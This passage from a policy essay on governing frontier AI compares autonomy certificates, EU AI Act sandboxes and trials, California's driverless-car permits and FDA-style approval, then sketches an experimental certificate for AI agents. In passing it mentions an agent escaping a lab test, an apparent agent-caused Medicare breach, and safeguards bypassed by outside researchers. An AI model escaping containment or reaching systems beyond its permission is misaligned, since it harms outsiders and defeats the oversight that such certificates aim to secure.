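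OpenAI proposed a weaker gate, also in June. As Khan (2026) describes it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate powerful models before release. It could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a gate is only as effective as the evaluator's staffing allows. An understaffed evaluator could still publish a warning, but the developer could ignore it.

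### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a certificate that limits how independently an agent may work. They define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | The user is | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | A collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
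| 3 | A consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | An approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | An observer | The user can read the agent's logs and switch it off |

The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can work at level 2 if its developer makes it consult the user often, and a simple one can work at level 5 if its task is easy.

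An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent will stay at or below that level. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would then run its own private tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a different environment, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to apply again, though the outside body could handle small changes quickly.

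Feng and colleagues also suggest how to measure the level. Testers first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add more help in each round until it reaches a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent. An agent that scores 55 per cent alone, 70 per cent with a user who only grants approvals, and 85 per cent with one who also gives advice belongs at level 3. But these scores measure how much help the agent needs, not how often it asks. A clumsy agent that acts without permission might get a low level because a person has to keep stepping in, and it would be especially risky to leave alone.

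The level is also a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because that depends heavily on the agent's tools. The certificate lists those tools, so a regulator could set conditions on them, but the proposal has no rules for doing so.

An autonomy certificate is only partly like an experimental certificate. It is similar in that it is used while a developer is deciding how much freedom to allow an agent, and it applies to one configuration in one environment. But it sets a limit that the developer has already shown the agent will respect, whereas an experimental certificate lets a test crew go beyond what anyone has shown. Feng and colleagues describe no steps for raising the limit, no fixed term and no procedure for withdrawing a certificate after an incident.

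### Trials that the law already allows

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for two kinds of trial for AI systems. One is the regulatory sandbox, in which a developer works on a new system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed on. (This is a legal arrangement, unlike the software sandboxes that confine agents.) If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, but the developer remains liable for damage to other people. At the end, the authority writes a report that the developer can use as evidence when seeking market approval.

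Article 60 of the Act allows real-world trials outside a sandbox for some high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The developer submits a plan to the authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police work, and can leave at any time and have their data deleted. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

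This last condition would rule out many trials of AI agents, because an employer can ignore a computer's ranking of job applicants but nobody can reverse an agent's publication of a secret. The Act also does not regulate most research and testing before release, unless the developer deliberately tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 would probably not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test, since its developer never planned a real-world trial.

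California's sequence of permits for self-driving cars is much more like aviation's. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company first tested with a trained driver behind the wheel, then without one, and finally applied for a deployment permit to offer the cars to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued these permits, while another state agency decided whether the company could carry passengers and charge them.

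| Condition | FAA experimental certificate | EU sandbox | EU real-world trial | California driverless test permit (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 years for testing, renewable | Depends on the project, can be extended | 6 months, plus 6 more with an explanation | 2 years, renewable |
| Area | An assigned area at first, and no dense population without permission | Set in the plan | Set in the plan | Roads and conditions that the company names |
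| Numbers | One aircraft | Set in the plan | Set in the plan | No general cap |
| Consent | Everyone aboard must know that the aircraft is experimental | Agreed with the authority for each real-world test | Informed consent from the people tested | Passengers choose to ride, but other road users have no say |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The FAA can suspend it at any time | A serious risk that nobody can reduce | A serious incident that the developer can't put right, or a breach of the rules | An unreasonable risk to the public, false information or a breach of the terms |

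None of these laws sets a general limit on how many people a trial may affect, although regulators can impose one. In August 2023, Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet at the DMV's request after one of its driverless cars collided with a fire engine. The reduced fleet was limited to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV went further and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. It said that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown it only video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the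 whole video over a poor connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the DMV's action moved it back to an earlier stage, much as a test crew returns to a speed it has already cleared. The DMV could do this because it had issued a separate permit for each stage. The charge of misrepresentation is just as relevant to AI, because a regulator learns most of what it knows about a trial from the company running it. OpenAI waited about a month after documenting the Medicare breach before telling the Australian government.

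### Does approval suit a technology that changes this quickly?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that AI is ready for approval regulation, by which they mean compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. They studied what makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s system for approving medicines work. A drug is a fixed molecule, the company behind it is known, and doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved product. Researchers also have decades of data on what usually goes wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will happen.

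A powerful AI model meets few of these conditions. Another company can retrain it or add tools, which makes it unclear whether the result is a new product. The firm that deploys a model may know too little about it to test it properly. The worst outcomes have no record from which to calculate a probability, and testers mostly look for dangers they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

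Enforcement is hard even where regulators have long experience. Drug companies owed 85 follow-up studies on medicines approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. The US government employs over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. AI developers could also move to countries with weaker rules.

These objections are stronger against a type certificate for AI than against an experimental one. To issue a type certificate, a regulator has to decide that a model is safe enough for the public, which requires risk estimates that nobody has. The regulator can permit an experiment after deciding only that a failure would stay contained and that the developer would notice it. Changes to the product are also less of a problem, because an experimental certificate can cover one configuration for a few months.

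Experiments are even harder to monitor than public releases, however, because they happen inside the company. The owners of large data centres can notice when somebody trains a huge model, because it takes so much computing power, but an agent that runs overnight looks much like any other job. The regulator would need access to logs, the right to inspect without warning and protection for employees who report violations, and even then a dishonest company could hide a great deal.

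Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. From 1906, the US government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market. It gained the power to review them before sale in the 1930s, and began requiring proof that they work only in 1962. AI regulators could learn in the same gradual way, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that there might be no good way to recover from the first catastrophe. This is another reason to supervise the tests themselves, which could supply evidence while fewer people are at risk.

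### The American dispute of 2026

In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a government review of new AI models before release. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) objected that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, whereas a language model can respond to an almost endless range of inputs in ways that even its developer can't predict. He concluded that an official certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". Lyons preferred to rely on companies' caution and on lawsuits after harm, and pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as evidence that this works.

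The executive order that followed in early June was milder than he had feared. Khan describes it as voluntary preclearance, meaning developers may submit a model for review before release but don't have to. Critics could still call it unworkable or a disguised form of licensing. Two cases from the same month help judge both criticisms, although neither is a clean test of the order.

One is the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the order came from the US Commerce Department and concerned foreign users' access. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, presumably because it couldn't separate them from foreign users quickly enough. The other is the small preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that the government requested.

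"Unworkable" is too strong, since OpenAI followed the request and the government got its delay, although nothing public shows that the delay prevented any harm. Lyons's narrower point about false security has better support, because two governments helped test Fable 5 before its release and outside researchers still got past its safeguards within days. But his alternative also failed here, since Anthropic had judged those safeguards robust enough too. The episode mainly shows that someone must be able to withdraw a model after release, even if the suspension was an overreaction, as Anthropic's later tests of weaker models suggest.

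The charge of disguised licensing is fairer. A company that needs the government's goodwill can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request, so the request works much like a licence, but without the published standard, deadline and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. Congress wrote export-control law to govern what leaves the country, so that law is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to use at home. These are objections to informal control, and Congress could answer them either by writing proper rules or by dropping the idea. Anthropic suggests, for example, that the agency might have to sue before it could stop a release, and that the agency should hold all equally capable models to the same standard.

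### Lawsuits and smaller firms

A compulsory licence would face legal challenges in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone may publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who had objected to needing a licence to publish encryption software. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument. The argument is weaker for a hosted service, and weaker still for an agent that logs into other people's computers.

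Approval can also protect a company from lawsuits by people its product has harmed. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law over that device. Anthropic opposes any such immunity for AI developers. An experimental certificate in particular should not give developers immunity, because the regulator would not have found the system safe.

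A federal law could also leave a gap in protection. OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws on the most serious risks with federal ones, and Khan warns that Congress might cancel the state laws years before the federal tests are ready.

Smaller firms worry instead about the cost of evaluation. If an evaluation cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Lyons argues that licensing therefore protects established companies from competition, and he was unsurprised when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for it in 2023. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for any start-up trying to catch up with the leaders.

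Size thresholds spare small firms the burden but can exempt dangerous models. Under Anthropic's figures, a company that earned $100 million from AI and spent $300 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Computing power is also an unreliable guide, because developers keep getting more capability from less of it. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, had outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Public money or free testing would help small firms without exempting them, and the EU already gives them free access to its sandboxes.

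### What an AI certificate would have to specify

None of these proposals or laws contains the certificate sketched here. It is an inference from the FAA's conditions, the European and Californian trials, and the failures of 2026.

| Term | What the certificate would state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the developer wants to learn, and why a simulation isn't enough |
| System | The exact model, instructions, tools and safeguards |
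| Limits | The agent's permissions, the longest unattended session and the number of agents running at once |
| Area | Every network and computer the agents may reach, with all others blocked |
| People | Users who know that the system is experimental, and outside organisations only if they have agreed in writing |
| Next step | One limit to raise, the predicted result, and the result that would stop the test |
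| Cut-off | An automatic stop, which the developer has tested and which acts within a set time |
| Reports | Deadlines for telling the regulator and anyone affected |
| Term | An end date, and the changes that require a new certificate |
| Withdrawal | Escape from the permitted area, false or late reports, or an unexplained result |

Only agents that could harm outsiders would need an experimental certificate. A developer might need one if its model can break into well-protected systems or will run unattended with internet access.

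A hypothetical certificate might allow 20 agents to work for up to two hours on a closed network until 31 March. The developer predicts that the safeguards will block no more than five forbidden actions in 100 sessions. If they block four, the developer may ask to extend the sessions to four hours. If they block 15, the developer has to find out why before continuing, even though no forbidden action got through. The regulator could approve routine steps within a day, but an agent's first connection outside the closed network would deserve a much closer review.

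The cut-off and the reporting deadline are the easiest terms to justify. An automatic stop would have ended OpenAI's September incident hours sooner and, at worst, lost part of a training run. Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach in August instead of September if the report had been due within three days of discovery.

Requiring written agreement would cost more, because developers could no longer test agents by letting them explore the open internet. They would have to build realistic copies of websites and company networks, or pay organisations for the use of real ones. A small firm could not afford to build these alone, but it could rent time on a shared test range that the regulator had already inspected, so its own application would only have to cover the agent.
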